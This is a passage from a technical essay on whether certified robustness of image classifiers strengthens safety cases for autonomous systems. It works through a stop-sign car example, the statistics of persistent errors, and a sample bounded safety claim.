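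Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the calculation finished within two hours only for models with up to four steps. The intervals also don't account for a change in conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by estimating a separate error rate for each environment condition. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) doesn't use error rates. It starts from the worst case, in which TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, and derives what the network must get right for the aircraft to stay safe, much like a perception contract.

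The robot and aircraft examples show that a controller can benefit from knowing which predictions to trust, and that a certificate can help to identify them. This conclusion is narrower than the one Mangal and colleagues draw. The examples don't show that making a network more robust makes the system safer. Certifiable networks are often less accurate, as with the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Horváth and colleagues, and the lower accuracy can make the system less safe on ordinary inputs.

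### A car that must stop at stop signs

Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres per hour and can read a stop sign from 60 metres away. It needs about 24 metres to stop under firm braking, which leaves 36 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to recognise the sign. At ten frames per second, its camera captures about 26 frames in that time. In each frame, a detector locates the sign and crops the image around it, and a classifier labels the crop.

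The argument that the car will stop needs at least five claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What a certificate for the classifier adds |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is visible from 60 metres | Road surveys, camera tests in rain and glare | Nothing |
| The detector finds the sign | Tests on recorded drives | Nothing |
| The classifier gives the right label | Tests on labelled signs | Small changes to the crop cannot alter the label |
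| Errors do not last through all 26 frames | Tests on complete approaches | Nothing |
| The brakes respond | Conventional engineering tests | Nothing |

Even for the claim about the label, the certificate helps only if the classifier labels the centre correctly, label constancy holds and the proof applies to the program that runs in the car. The detector must also crop the same part of the image after the image is changed. If an attacker makes the detector shift the crop by one pixel, the classifier receives an image far outside the ball.

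Physical attacks also usually change the image by more than the certified radius. Mangal and colleagues cite patches that made networks misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs. Suppose stickers cover 50 pixels of a 32 by 32 pixel crop and change all three colour values of each covered pixel by 100 levels out of 255. The ℓ2 size of this change is (100/255) × √150 ≈ 4.8, which is 34 times the common certified radius of 36/255. The certificate is more relevant if an attacker can make small changes to the image data between the camera and the network, but such an attacker might also be able to replace the whole image.

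Lasting errors are the hardest part of the argument. If one sign in a thousand is so faded or dirty that the network misreads it in every frame, the car fails at one sign in a thousand, however many frames it records. A classifier that misread 5% of frames would have about a 1 in 10³⁴ chance of misreading all 26 if every error were independent, but lasting errors violate that assumption, so the figure should not be believed. The developer therefore has to count each complete approach to a sign as a single test. By the rule of three, showing that the car misreads fewer than one sign in a million would take about 3 million approaches without a failure.

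Certificates don't solve this problem, but they can help identify cases where it is worse. A car moving at this speed travels 1.4 metres between frames, so the next image lies outside the ball around the last one. If the car is standing still, the next image may lie inside the ball. A certified wrong label will then stay wrong, because camera noise within the radius can't change it, though noise might have corrected a fragile error.

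The controller can still make good use of certificates, as the robot did. It could treat every sign without a certificate as a possible stop sign and slow down. The classifier could then cause the car to drive through a stop sign only if it kept giving certified wrong labels until the car reached the sign. By Laidlaw and Feizi's bound, an attacker whose budget is within the certified radius can't raise the rate of certified wrong labels above the classifier's ordinary error rate. However, the car would also slow down for many signs that don't require it.

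How much certified perception improves a safety case depends on the case's other claims. Suppose that in 100,000 approaches to a stop sign, a tree hides the sign 20 times, the detector misses it 10 times, the classifier misreads it throughout the approach 10 times, and the brakes fail once. The car then fails to stop in at most 41 approaches. A perfect defence against small pixel changes could prevent only the misreadings that such changes cause, and on ordinary roads they may cause none of the 10.

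### A claim that an engineer could defend

A defensible statement in a safety case must specify the network, the data, the permitted change to the input and the assumptions. Cullen and colleagues likewise want developers to present certificates as limited assurances for particular attacks, radii and data. The statement should also give a figure for a group of images rather than a guarantee about a single image.

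Suppose a developer tests 10,000 photographs that played no part in training or choosing the network. If 9,200 are both correctly classified and certified, Hoeffding's inequality allows a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which leaves 90.8%. The developer could then write:

> We tested version 4.2 of the sign classifier, as it runs on the car's computer, on 10,000 cropped photographs of different traffic signs, chosen at random from daytime drives in dry weather. For 9,200 of them, the classifier gave our annotators' label, and we proved that it would still do so if every pixel value in the crop changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For new signs from the same source, we claim with 95% confidence that the classifier labels at least 90.8% correctly, even if an attacker makes changes of this size. This assumes that the annotators' labels are right and that such small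 changes never turn one sign into another. We do not claim that any individual label is correct, that the detector finds every sign, or that these results hold for stickers, dirt, rain or darkness.
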